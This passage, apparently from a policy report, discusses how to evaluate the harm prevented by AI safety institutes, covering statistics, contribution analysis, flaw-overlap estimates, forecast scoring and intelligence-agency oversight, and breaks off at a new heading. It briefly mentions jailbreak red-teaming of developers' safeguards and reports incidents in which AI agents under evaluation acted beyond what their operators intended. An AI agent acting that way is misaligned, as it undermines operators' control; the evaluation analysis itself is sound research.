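The counterfactual, what would have happened without the institute, is also hard to define when several organisations work on the same problem. Suppose a would-be attacker faces a model that refuses, a filter that the institute helped to strengthen, and a supplier that checks who is buying dangerous materials. If each of these alone would have stopped the attack, removing the institute's work changes nothing, and the same is true of the other two safeguards. Assessing each safeguard separately would therefore credit none of them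 with preventing the attack, even though together they prevented it.

For this reason evaluators separate attribution, showing that the institute caused the result, from contribution, showing that it was one of several causes. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, made a related point about harm that does happen. She objected that Anthropic's first safety framework counted only disasters that a model directly caused and that wouldn't have occurred without it, which left out indirect causes, such as a model that sets off an arms race between countries. An equally strict rule for prevention would ignore an institute whose warning led a health ministry to prepare better.

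The British government has paid for one attempt to measure AISI's impact. According to DSIT's *AISI Monitoring and Evaluation Scoping study* (2024), the research company Ipsos won a £375,000 contract to propose several evaluation designs and then carry one out by March 2026. DSIT wanted the evaluation to cover AISI's first two years, including how well the organisation had matured and its early effect on research, the new field of AI safety and international agreement. These are outputs and outcomes, and the list doesn't include harm avoided. The findings were due in early 2026 but don't seem to be public.

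### Why waiting for data fails

The obvious method is to wait and count disasters. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 2 per cent a year without an institute and 1.8 per cent with one, so the institute removes a tenth of the risk. A standard statistical test accepts a 5 per cent chance of seeing an effect that isn't there (the significance level) and aims for an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that is (the power). The number of years it needs in each group is approximately

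n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two yearly chances, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. With 0.02 and 0.018, the sum is 7.85 × 0.0373 ÷ 0.000004, or about 73,000. An evaluator would have to observe 73,000 years with the institute and another 73,000 without it. Even if the institute halved the risk to 1 per cent, the test would need about 2,300 years of each.

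A shorter wait provides almost no evidence. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 82 per cent at the higher risk and 83 per cent at the lower one. Someone who thought it equally likely that the institute worked or didn't should raise their estimate that it worked from 50 per cent to 50.5 per cent after ten years without a disaster. A single disaster would also be weak evidence, since it could easily happen at either level of risk.

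An undetectable effect may be worth paying for. If a disaster would cost £100 billion, cutting its yearly chance by 0.2 percentage points is worth £200 million a year on average, more than three times AISI's budget if that is about £60 million. So a minister shouldn't close an institute because the disaster record shows no effect, or praise it because there hasn't been a disaster.

Counting works when disasters are common. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) estimates what the US government gains by preparing for floods, storms and fires. It uses thousands of observations of American counties over several presidential terms, and in 95 per cent of them at least one event had caused $50,000 or more of damage in the three years before an election.

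"Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy" (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that 1 per cent more spending on preparedness led to about 0.105 per cent less damage in the next four years. Average preparedness spending was $670 million over two terms, so 1 per cent was $6.7 million. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so the saving was about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for every dollar spent. After adding the benefits in later years, and allowing for interest and wear, the paper estimates a total of about $15 for every dollar. This is an average for the projects the government chose, so the next project might return less. Nobody can do the same calculation for AI disasters, because there isn't a comparable record of damage.

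### Contribution analysis

Without that record, an evaluator can still check whether each step between the institute's work and a safer world took place. John Mayne, formerly of Canada's national audit office, developed contribution analysis for programmes that can't run an experiment. *Contribution Analysis*, a guide for managers published by the agricultural research initiative ILAC, sets out his six steps. The table applies them to an institute.

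| Step | What an institute's evaluator would do |
|---|---|
| Set out the attribution problem | Ask whether the institute's tests made a developer's safeguards harder to break, and list who else was working on them |
| Develop a theory of change and its risks | Write down each link from test to report to fix, and what could break it |
| Gather existing evidence | Collect test logs, the developer's replies and retest results |
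| Assemble the story and the challenges to it | Mark each link as strong or weak and show the result to critics |
| Seek more evidence | Work on the weak links only, for example by interviewing the developer's engineers |
| Revise the story | Strengthen it, change it or drop the claim, then repeat if necessary |

Under Mayne's scheme, the evaluator can infer a contribution if the theory is reasonable, the institute did the work, the expected results followed, and the evaluator has accounted for other influences. He also advised checking at the start whether a programme of that size could plausibly make an important contribution. This check matters for an institute, which may spend a few weeks on a model that the developer's own staff have tested for months.

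The method is easiest to use when earlier research has already proved the later links in the causal chain. Mayne's example is a vaccination programme. If nurses give the vaccinations, the evaluator can assume that people become immune without waiting for an outbreak, because previous programmes have shown it. An AI institute can't do this yet. It can show that a developer fixed a jailbreak, but no body of research shows how many attacks that prevents.

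Mayne described a real evaluation of a project to improve planning and monitoring in agricultural research organisations. The evaluators built a theory of change and recognised that pressure from donors and public sector reform could also explain the improvements. They asked people how much the project had contributed and tried to check the answers against other evidence. Mayne thought they should have analysed the other influences more closely and compared the participants with similar organisations outside the project. Christian Aid (2015), a British charity, used the method in Kenya to evaluate its governance work, which it regards as hard to measure.

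Contribution analysis doesn't give the size of an effect. The consultancy Itad warns in *Tools and Tips* (2021) that the method isn't suited to measuring return on investment or establishing attribution. It's better at explaining what part each organisation played. A Treasury official couldn't use it to work out how many pounds of damage AISI prevents per pound spent.

Contribution analysis may also be too easy to pass. Under the standard that Mayne later set with Befani, quoted in TASO's *Contribution analysis briefing*, a programme was "a contributory cause" if its steps and assumptions held up in practice and the evaluator accounted for other major influences. An institute usually writes its own theory of change, and most of the steps in it will have happened in some form, so the evaluator will tend to conclude that the institute contributed something. An evaluator can guard against this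 by writing down in advance what would count as no contribution, such as evidence that the developer had already scheduled most of the fixes.

### Process tracing

Process tracing examines a single case in more detail. The evaluator lists the possible explanations for an event, works out what evidence each would leave, and looks for it. Suppose a developer fixed a jailbreak. The institute's report might have prompted the fix, the developer's own testers might have found the fault first, or a member of the public might have reported it.

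Some evidence can only rule an explanation out. As with tracing policy documents, the institute's report can't have caused a fix that came before it, but a later fix is only weak evidence that the report caused it. Other evidence, such as an engineer's note citing the report, can strongly support an explanation, though its absence proves little.

To make a rough estimate, the evaluator might assume, before reading the notes, that there is a 50 per cent chance the institute's report was the cause. They might also assume that engineers cite such a report 60 per cent of the time when it was the cause, and 3 per cent of the time when it wasn't. If the note cites the report, the chance that it was the cause rises to about 95 per cent (0.60 ÷ 0.63). If the note doesn't, the chance falls to about 29 per cent (0.40 ÷ 1.37). The assumed percentages are guesses, but writing them down lets critics challenge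 them.

The flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent come closest to a public case of prevented harm. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report, so the report very probably prompted the fix. But we don't know what OpenAI would have done without it. Its own staff might have found the flaws a week later, before any attacker did, in which case CAISI's work brought the fix forward by a week. Process tracing is much better at establishing why something happened than what would have happened otherwise.

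The physician John Snow ran into the same difficulty in London in 1854. He suspected that a water pump in Broad Street was spreading cholera. One of his best pieces of evidence was the death from cholera of a woman in Hampstead, miles from the outbreak, who had water from that pump brought to her because she liked the taste. Snow persuaded the local authorities to remove the pump's handle. He was right about the cause, but many residents had already fled and new cases were already falling, so he couldn't say how many deaths the removal had prevented.

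### Counting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, and near misses are usually far more common than disasters. For example, a model might give someone working instructions for a weapon, but the police might arrest that person for another reason. Evaluators can count near misses, which should also become rarer if an institute reduces risk.

Counting near misses would require a shared definition, a common reporting form for developers, institutes and police, and a record of what stopped the harm in each case. It would also require a denominator, such as the number of conversations that month, because near misses can rise with use even if each conversation becomes safer.

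Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, the space agency, rather than to the regulator that can take away their licences. AISI is in a similar position because it isn't a regulator, although developers may still worry about what it tells ministers.

More events make an effect easier to detect, but a record of near misses could still show only a very large effect within a few years, not a modest one. Suppose there are 40 near misses a year and an institute cuts them by a tenth, to 36. Detecting this with the same significance and power would take about 37 years of data with the institute and 37 without. If the institute halved near misses instead, 14 months of each would be enough.

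The number of reported near misses can also rise because an institute is doing its job. Suppose the true number falls from 80 a year to 60, while better monitoring raises the share that people report from 50 to 80 per cent. Reports rise from 40 to 48, and the institute appears to have made things worse. Near misses may also have different causes from disasters. If most of them come from careless users, a large reduction could leave the risk from a skilled terrorist unchanged.

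Institutes can cause near misses themselves. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the incident that AISI disclosed in August was one of several across the sector in which AI agents under evaluation did things their operators hadn't intended. The record should include near misses that institutes cause.

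### Asking experts what would have happened

An evaluator can also ask experts to estimate the counterfactual. The usual procedure is to give several of them the same file on a fault, ask each privately for a probability, let them discuss their reasons, and then ask again. The question should be how likely it was that the developer would have found and fixed the fault before release. Asking only whether the developer would have found it is too vague, because the developer might have found it a year after an attacker did.

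Suppose five experts estimate the chance that the developer would have fixed a severe jailbreak without the institute, and they answer 20, 40, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. The average is 54 per cent, so the institute gets credit for 46 per cent of a fix. If the experts gave the same answers for each of 12 severe faults, the institute would get credit for about 5.5 fixes. Using only the lowest estimate would give 9.6 fixes, and using only the highest would give 1.2. The evaluator should publish this range along with the average.

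The choice of experts matters because those who know most usually work for a developer or an institute. In The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks AI safeguards at AISI, said of the companies that "they actually strengthen their system with us". His opinion is useful because he has seen the process up close, but he also has an interest in AISI getting credit. A developer's safety staff have the opposite interest, because every fault they would have missed without the institute reflects badly on them.

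Independent experts can be wrong too. AISI's specialists predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy test, and one solved it at the first attempt. Testing showed that this forecast was wrong, but nobody can check an estimate of what a developer would have done without AISI.

The evaluator can partly check the experts' estimates using faults in the developer's records that its own staff had found before the institute reported them. The evaluator mixes these into the files without telling the experts. If the experts put the average chance that the developer would have found these faults itself at only 50 per cent, they are underrating the developer and giving the institute too much credit.

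An experiment would be better still. Suppose an institute finds 40 minor faults well before a model's release. An auditor picks 20 at random for the institute to report immediately, and the institute holds back the other 20 for two weeks. If the developer finds 6 of the withheld faults itself, it would have found about 30 per cent of such faults within two weeks without help. The developer would have to agree to this beforehand, and the institute would have to report all the faults before release. The institute could never hold back a severe fault, so the experiment would leave out the cases that matter most.

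### Comparing tested and untested models

Another approach is to compare models that an institute tested with models it didn't and see which caused more harm after release. This comparison is prone to selection bias, because the models that AISI tests before release come from developers that agreed to testing, and those developers may be more careful in other ways.

The table uses invented numbers for 40 releases. It shows how many had a serious safety incident within a year.

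| | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developers | 4 of 20 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Other developers | 3 of 5 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| All | 7 of 25 (28%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Testing had no effect on the incident rate, although the bottom row makes it look as if testing cut the rate by about 40 per cent. The tested group contained more models from careful developers, and those models had fewer incidents whether or not the institute tested them.

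The bias can also make an institute look less effective than it is. AISI has focused on models likely to match or surpass the best, and these may attract more attackers. The tested models could then have more incidents than the untested ones even if testing prevented many.

Healy and Malhotra faced the same problem. Preparedness money went disproportionately to counties that had recently had disasters. Damage in those counties would probably have fallen anyway, because a more normal period tends to follow an unusually bad one. When they controlled for earlier damage and relief spending, the estimated benefit of preparedness shrank by about a fifth. They could make this correction because they had thousands of records.

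DSIT has tried something similar with grants to space companies. Its analysts used propensity score matching, which estimates how likely each company was to get a grant and then compares companies that got one with equally likely companies that didn't. They also tried building an artificial comparison group out of several similar companies. DSIT called this a proof of concept and listed small samples, missing data and long delays among the problems.

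These problems would be worse for AI models. An institute would need roughly 100 releases in each group to reliably detect even a true difference as large as 28 versus 47 per cent, and it might see only 20 qualifying releases in a year. By the time it had 200, the early models would be too old to compare with the late ones.

An interruption in access could help researchers compare tested and untested models, because it can stop an institute from testing a model for reasons unrelated to how careful the developer is. The White House request of autumn 2026 might have allowed such a comparison if it had lasted longer, but Mythos 5.1 is the only model AISI is confirmed to have missed, and one model isn't enough. The American institute could also still test the models AISI missed, so a comparison would show only what AISI adds to American testing.

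### What two lists of flaws reveal

An evaluator can learn more by comparing the flaws that an institute and a developer each found in the same model. When AISI was founded, critics said it risked duplicating the companies' own work (Eastern Eye, *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*). This comparison would test that criticism directly, but neither AISI nor its American counterpart seems to have published one.

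Suppose the developer found 40 flaws in a model and the institute found 20, with 10 on both lists. Half of the institute's findings duplicated the developer's. Together they found 50 different flaws (40 + 20 − 10), including 10 that only the institute found.

The overlap also gives an estimate of how many flaws both missed. The developer found 40 flaws, and the institute found 10 of those, or a quarter. If the institute was equally good at finding all the others, the 20 flaws it found are a quarter of the total, so the model has 80. Together they found 50, which leaves 30 that neither found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

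The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. If the lists had 7 flaws in common, the estimated total would be 114, and with 13 it would be 62. Somebody also has to decide when two differently worded jailbreaks are the same flaw, which could easily change the overlap by two or three.

The bigger problem is that the calculation assumes one tester's chance of finding a flaw doesn't depend on whether the other found it. In practice, both testers will find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. The next table shows a model with 140 flaws that produces the same two lists.

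| | Flaws | Found by the developer | Found by the institute | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| Hard | 120 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 140 | 40 | 20 | 10 |

The evaluator would still calculate 80 and conclude that 30 flaws remained unknown, but the true number is 90. The easy flaws made the lists overlap more than they would have if every flaw had been equally hard to find, so the testers looked more thorough than they were.

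Shared blind spots are the extreme case, in which neither tester has any chance of finding a flaw. If both test only in English, 100 more flaws that appear only in Swahili would leave both lists unchanged, and the estimate would stay at 80. Kasirzadeh gives reasons to expect such gaps. Testers can't try every possible input, their expertise and creativity may not match an attacker's, and people may use a model in ways no tester thought of. She also points out that attackers could combine several models that are each safe alone, which a developer and an institute would both miss if they each tested one model at a time.

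So the evaluator should usually treat 80 as a minimum. The exception is when the two testers divide the work. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institutes lists of known weaknesses, and a sensible tester would look for others. The two testers' own lists would then overlap less, which would make the estimated total too high and the institute's share of unique finds look better than if both had started from nothing. To avoid this, the two could work separately for the first few days, give their lists to an auditor, and only then share what they know.

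The 10 flaws that only the institute found are an upper limit on its contribution to that model's known flaws, since the developer might have found some of them later. They are also a much better estimate of the difference the institute made than the total of 20. But like the other methods, this comparison can't show how many of the 10 an attacker would have used.

### Who gets credit for prevention

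Even a good estimate of prevented harm may not persuade the politicians who set an institute's budget, because voters may not reward prevention. Healy and Malhotra compared US presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending in each county. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no significant effect on votes, even though it saved far more than it cost.

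The government's spending followed the same pattern. From 1985 to 2004 it spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief, about 16 times as much.

Voters may fail to reward preparedness because they are indifferent to shared benefits in general, not to prevention in particular. Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded only the relief that the government paid directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, and not relief that went to whole communities, such as money for clearing debris. Their evidence pointed more towards this explanation than towards another they listed, that voters can't see the disaster that preparedness prevented. Indifference to shared benefits would be equally bad for an institute, because everyone shares the benefit of a safer AI model.

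Healy and Malhotra also tested whether voters were simply impatient. They looked at projects that started and finished within one presidential term, and separately at spending in the last year before an election. Neither test changed the result much.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that the public does care about prevention. In their national surveys, large majorities of Americans wanted more spending on it, even if this meant higher taxes or less relief. Many respondents brought up prevention before the questions mentioned it. Ballot measures for disaster prevention were also as likely to pass as other ballot measures.

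The two studies are compatible because Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted after the government had spent the money, while Gilens and colleagues mostly measured what people said they wanted. Voters may support prevention but not know which politicians funded it, whereas relief is easier to notice because it follows a disaster that is already in the news. Politicians may also misread the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that legislators typically think the public cares more about disaster relief than preparedness.

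If lack of information is the problem, an institute could earn more credit by publishing more, but this could distort its work. An institute that depends on publicity has a reason to describe every finding as a narrow escape, much as counter-terrorism agencies can be tempted to advertise the plots they foil. It also has a reason to favor dramatic jailbreaks over dull improvements in monitoring that might prevent more harm.

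The year-2000 computer problem is a well-known case in which many people later doubted the value of prevention. Older programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent years correcting them, and few serious failures occurred when the date arrived. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had been exaggerated.

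Engineers could settle part of this argument by setting the clock on an unrepaired copy of a program forward to January 2000 and seeing what broke. Evaluators of AI institutes usually lack such a test, but an institute could do something similar if a developer kept the version of a model and its filters from before the fixes. A year later, testers who knew nothing about the original findings could attack both versions with the methods criminals were then using. If the old version gave way in ten minutes and the new one lasted seven hours, the fixes had made a real difference to attackers. The testers would still need the overlap or delay methods to work out which fixes the developer would have made without the institute.

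## How intelligence and counter-terrorism agencies are evaluated

Long before AI safety institutes existed, intelligence and counter-terrorism agencies struggled to prove that they had prevented harm, because many of their successes are attacks that never happened and much of the evidence is secret. Governments and researchers have still tried to evaluate these agencies, and some methods have worked much better than others.

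### Counting foiled plots

In June 2013 newspapers revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The NSA relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001. The agency's director, General Keith Alexander, defended its surveillance by saying it had helped against 54 terrorist plots or similar events around the world.

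At a hearing that October, Alexander agreed under questioning from senators that not all 54 cases were plots and that only 13 had any link to the United States. He also accepted that the phone records had been decisive in only one or two. Most of the 54 involved a second surveillance programme, which targets foreigners abroad.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, then examined the phone records programme with access to classified briefings. Its January 2014 report looked closely at individual investigations, according to Free Government Information. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made "a concrete difference", Courthouse News reported. It recommended ending the programme, partly for this reason and partly because of privacy and legal concerns.

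A panel appointed by President Obama had reached a similar view a month earlier, finding that investigators could readily have got the useful records in time with ordinary court orders. So even when a phone record helped, collecting everybody's records had added little.

Two members of the board dissented. The Daily Dot quoted an argument from the board's published documents that intelligence work is "cumulative" and the programme can make a country safer without supplying the clue that stops an attack. This is reasonable, since quickly ruling out a suspect frees investigators for other work. But no list of cases could refute it, so a programme defended this way needs some other measurable benefit, such as hours saved.

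The board's method could also produce findings in an agency's favour. In July 2014 the board judged the other programme, which targeted foreigners abroad, to be valuable. It reached both verdicts by reading case files, and the total of 54 was no substitute for that. An evaluator could ask much the same questions about an AI safety institute's claimed successes.

| Question | Answer for the US claim | Equivalent for an AI institute |
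|---|---|---|
| Was the threat real? | Not all 54 were plots | Could an ordinary attacker have used the fault? |
| Did this programme contribute? | Phone records were decisive in one or two | Did the institute's report reach the developer before the fix? |
| Would the result have been the same anyway? | Ordinary court orders could have produced the useful records | Would the developer's own testers have caught the fault in time? |

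As far as is publicly known, no independent reviewer has asked these questions about the "dozens of vulnerabilities" that AISI's director claimed in December 2025. The true number could be nearly as high as he suggested, but the American case is a good reason not to assume so.

### Scoring forecasts

Intelligence agencies also make predictions, which anyone with access to them can check once the date has passed. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The forecasts came from two teams in Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat that covered the Middle East and Africa (regions from Yirka (2014), *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*). The results describe only these two teams, and other agencies could be more or less accurate.

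The forecasts were about specific events. One example in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months. Another gave a 9 in 10 chance that distrust would stop a country and an armed group from forming a stronger alliance.

Mandel and Barnes measured two kinds of accuracy. Calibration is whether events happen as often as the forecaster says they will, so about 90 of every 100 events with a 90 per cent forecast should happen. Discrimination is whether the forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. If war breaks out in 5 per cent of countries, a forecaster who gives every country a 5 per cent chance has perfect calibration but no discrimination. The Canadian analysts did very well on both.

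Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, which is some evidence that an agency's advice gets worse when experienced staff leave. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, as they gave less extreme probabilities than their record justified.

In a larger study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) tested whether high scores simply reflected easy questions, and found no evidence that this was the main explanation. For instance, the reports' key judgements were as accurate as their other forecasts.

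Vague writing also limited the larger study. Of the 3,622 forecasts it collected, only 2,013 used words, such as "likely", that the researchers could convert into a number, which left 44 per cent without a usable probability. If analysts were vaguer when they were less sure, the good scores could partly reflect the exclusion of those forecasts.

Asking outsiders to estimate the probabilities that intelligence reports leave out doesn't work well either. A study of a prediction market inside the US intelligence agencies had people read intelligence reports and estimate the probabilities the reports implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a commentary on that study, points out that these estimates closely matched the readers' own opinions, so they may not reflect what the reports implied.

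An institute can avoid this by giving each prediction a probability and a date. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always predicting 50 per cent scores 0.25. The table shows five invented predictions for the end of a year.

| Prediction | Probability | Happened? | Squared difference |
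|---|---|---|---|
| A model solves the institute's hardest cyber test | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| An open-weight model matches last year's best closed model at hacking | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| A model beats biology experts on a new laboratory task | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Testers find a universal jailbreak in every new model | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| One developer's safeguards last 20 hours against an expert | 20% | No | 0.04 |

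The average squared difference is 0.28, slightly worse than the 0.25 from saying 50 per cent every time, and most of it comes from the first prediction. AISI made a similar mistake when it predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy test. Outsiders can't score that prediction without knowing how sure AISI was. The squared difference is 0.81 if it was 90 per cent sure and 0.36 if it was 60 per cent sure.

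Five predictions are too few to judge a forecaster. Even with 20 predictions made at 80 per cent confidence, a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect 16 to come true, but anything from 13 to 19 would be unsurprising. An institute would need to make dozens of predictions a year, which is possible because it tests many abilities on many models.

Predictions of harm are a poor basis for scoring an institute, because a good warning can prevent the predicted harm. If an institute predicts a wave of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals and the hospitals improve their defences in time to prevent it, the institute's score gets worse. Predictions of what models will be able to do are less affected, because a warning rarely stops developers from making models more capable.

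### Giving outsiders security clearance

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee is a statutory committee of MPs and peers. Its members routinely see highly classified material and in return are subject to the Official Secrets Act, according to Civil Service World's *Security watchdogs take aim at Cabinet Office*. The committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) lists seven organisations under its oversight. They are MI5, SIS, GCHQ, and the intelligence and security parts of the Ministry of Defence, the Cabinet Office and the Home Office.

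The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee chooses its own subjects, questions ministers and agency heads, and writes reports. In 2023 it strongly criticised the government for devoting too few resources to the threat from China, and ministers later acknowledged that more were needed. The committee may not have caused this, but only people who had seen the classified evidence could have made the criticism with much authority.

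Before the Intelligence and Security Committee publishes a report, the Prime Minister has to consider whether anything in it would harm the agencies' work. By convention, the committee asks for a reply within ten days, as it did when it sent him its report on Iran on 27 March 2025 (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2025). The published version leaves out whatever the government and the committee agree to remove.

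The public can still read the committee's conclusions and see whether ministers accept its recommendations, but usually can't check the conclusions against the evidence. For example, the committee might report that an agency took "***" months to act on a warning, and that this was too slow. Readers can't tell whether the delay was two months or twenty. They have to trust the committee, so its independence matters more than that of a body whose evidence is public.

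Governments can also delay a report they dislike. The Intelligence and Security Committee planned to publish its report on Russian interference in British politics in March 2019, but it didn't appear until after the December election, when a new committee published it. According to the Institute for Government, a British think tank, the delay seems to have been more about the report's conclusions than its secrets. A safer arrangement is to let the reviewers decide what to remove. In March 2026 the committee read a proposed redaction to a document that MPs had demanded from the government and directed that it be made, according to its *Press Notice* (2026).

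The committee's worst problem has been its dependence on the Cabinet Office, which controlled its staff and resources although the committee oversees parts of that department. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) argued that an oversight body shouldn't sit inside an organisation it oversees. By December its *Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025) described the situation in the period under review as "critical". According to Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in April 2026 that the Cabinet Office had agreed to the increase in resources the committee had requested, but the increase doesn't settle who controls those resources.

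The government moved AISI to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, so if Parliament asked the committee to review AISI, the department that runs AISI would also influence the committee's budget.

### Reviewing the research

Researchers can also evaluate particular counter-terrorism measures, whichever agency uses them. In a systematic review, they try to find every study on a question, discard the weak ones by rules set in advance, and combine the findings of the rest. *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) found more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, of which only seven contained moderately rigorous evaluations of a counter-terrorism programme.

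Some of the measures failed or even made terrorism more likely, according to *Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, the US Department of Justice's summary of the review. Hijackings fell after airports introduced metal detectors, for example, but other kinds of attack rose. An evaluator who counted only hijackings would have called the detectors a complete success. An AI institute that measured only the models it tests could make the same mistake, since attackers can switch to other models.

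Good studies were scarce because attacks are rare, agencies keep their work secret, and officials seldom leave a comparable place unprotected for researchers to use as a comparison. Lack of money was not the cause. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (van Um and Pisoiu, 2015) cites an estimate that the US allocated more than one trillion dollars to fighting terrorism from 2001 to 2011. The review therefore shows that governments knew very little about what worked, not that nothing worked. The review is also 20 years old, and researchers have had time to do better since.

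AI institutes could prepare for such a review now by agreeing to run the same experiment and pool the results, so that no single institute needs enough faults to settle the question alone. In the delayed-reporting experiment described earlier, a developer found 6 of 20 withheld minor faults by itself, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 per cent. If five institutes each withheld 20 faults and developers found 30 of the 100, the range would narrow to about 21 to 40 per cent.

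### What the cyber security centre publishes

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes figures on its work every year, even though it is part of GCHQ, one of Britain's most secretive agencies. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) gives the figures for the year to August 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* (2025) gives those for the year before.

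| | Year to August 2025 | Year to August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of cyber attacks | 1,727 | 1,831 | +6% |
| Incidents needing the centre's support | 429 | 337 | −21% |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 | −61% |

None of these rows measures how well the centre did its job. The first depends on how many victims come forward, the second on how many need help, and the third on how the centre's staff grade the incidents they see. The number of nationally significant incidents rose from 89 to 204, then fell to 80.

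Responding to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review, Jarnecki (2025) took the rise in serious incidents as a sign that British strategy might not be working fast enough. By the same reasoning, the fall in 2026 would be a sign of success, but the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, launched the 2026 figures with a warning that Britain might soon face an unprecedented rise in incidents. ITPro reported the figure of 80 without explaining the drop. A change this large needs an explanation, since it could mean that attackers were less successful, that the year before included an unusual run of attacks, or that the grading changed.

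Even clear totals can become garbled when others repeat them. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reported over 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in 12 months, about 75 per cent of them linked to hostile states, or roughly 12 or 13 a month. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) implies 40 a month, more than three times as many. At least one of them is wrong about the period, and a published table with dates would have shown which.

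Other figures are closer to outcomes. The centre's Early Warning service told 8,500 organisations that an attacker might be inside their systems. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that enrolment in the service rose 52 per cent, and that certificates under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme for basic security, rose almost 20 per cent. These increases show that organisations chose to act. It would be more useful to know how many of the 8,500 removed an attacker, and how quickly.

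The NCSC also publishes what it learned from the incidents it handled, in *7 things we learned* (2026). According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), most successful attacks used familiar weaknesses, and even state-linked attackers often relied on faults for which a fix already existed. These findings are uncomfortable for the NCSC, which has spent ten years telling organisations to fix such weaknesses, and they are more informative than the number 337.

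The centre also makes predictions with dates. It thinks it "highly likely" that criminals or hostile states will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). On the scale used in British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 per cent. techUK's summary changed the phrase to "likely", which means about 55 to 75 per cent. If no such attack happens by then, the squared difference between forecast and outcome is 0.72 for an 85 per cent forecast and 0.42 for a 65 per cent one. Scoring the prediction also requires deciding what counts as AI-powered and whether "by 2028" means the start or the end of the year.

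### What an AI institute can copy

Forecast scoring is the easiest of these methods for an AI safety institute to copy. An institute could record every prediction it makes about models, with a probability, a deadline and the name of someone outside the institute who will decide whether it came true. The record can include secret predictions, because a reviewer with security clearance can score them and publish only the average. The institute should also compare its score with that of a simple rule, such as assuming that the recent trend in AI abilities will continue. If the rule does better, the institute's forecasts add little.

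Reviewers with security clearance could examine an institute's confidential findings, as the American board examined the phone records programme. They should choose the cases themselves from a complete log, and access agreements would have to let them see the developer's replies as well as the institute's reports. Parliament should pay them, and the reviewers should decide what to leave out of the published version. They may still miss faults in the testing unless some of them have technical skill, which politicians with security clearance often lack.

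The cyber centre is part of a secret agency, yet it publishes how many cases it handled without naming the victims. An AI institute could similarly publish counts of its findings by severity, and note whenever it changes a definition.

The comparison is also limited because AI institutes publish far more than intelligence agencies do, including research papers, some test results and their testing software. A university can rerun a published test on a public model, which outsiders can't do with an agency's interceptions. An institute therefore needs security-cleared reviewers only for its confidential work, and it shouldn't use secrecy to excuse a lack of evidence about the rest.

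An AI safety institute depends on the companies it tests for access, whereas an intelligence agency doesn't ask its targets for permission to watch them. Reviewers with security clearance could compare the institute's confidential findings with its public ones to see whether it has softened any to keep that access.

This dependence helps evaluators in one way. A developer's engineers can show when they first learned of a fault and what they had already planned to do about it, whereas a terrorist won't truthfully explain why an attack never happened.

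## Comparing institutes across countries

Ministers also want to know how their institute compares with those in other countries. The institutes differ in size, legal powers and purpose, and the published figures come from different years, so a meaningful comparison takes a lot of work.

### Ten bodies side by side

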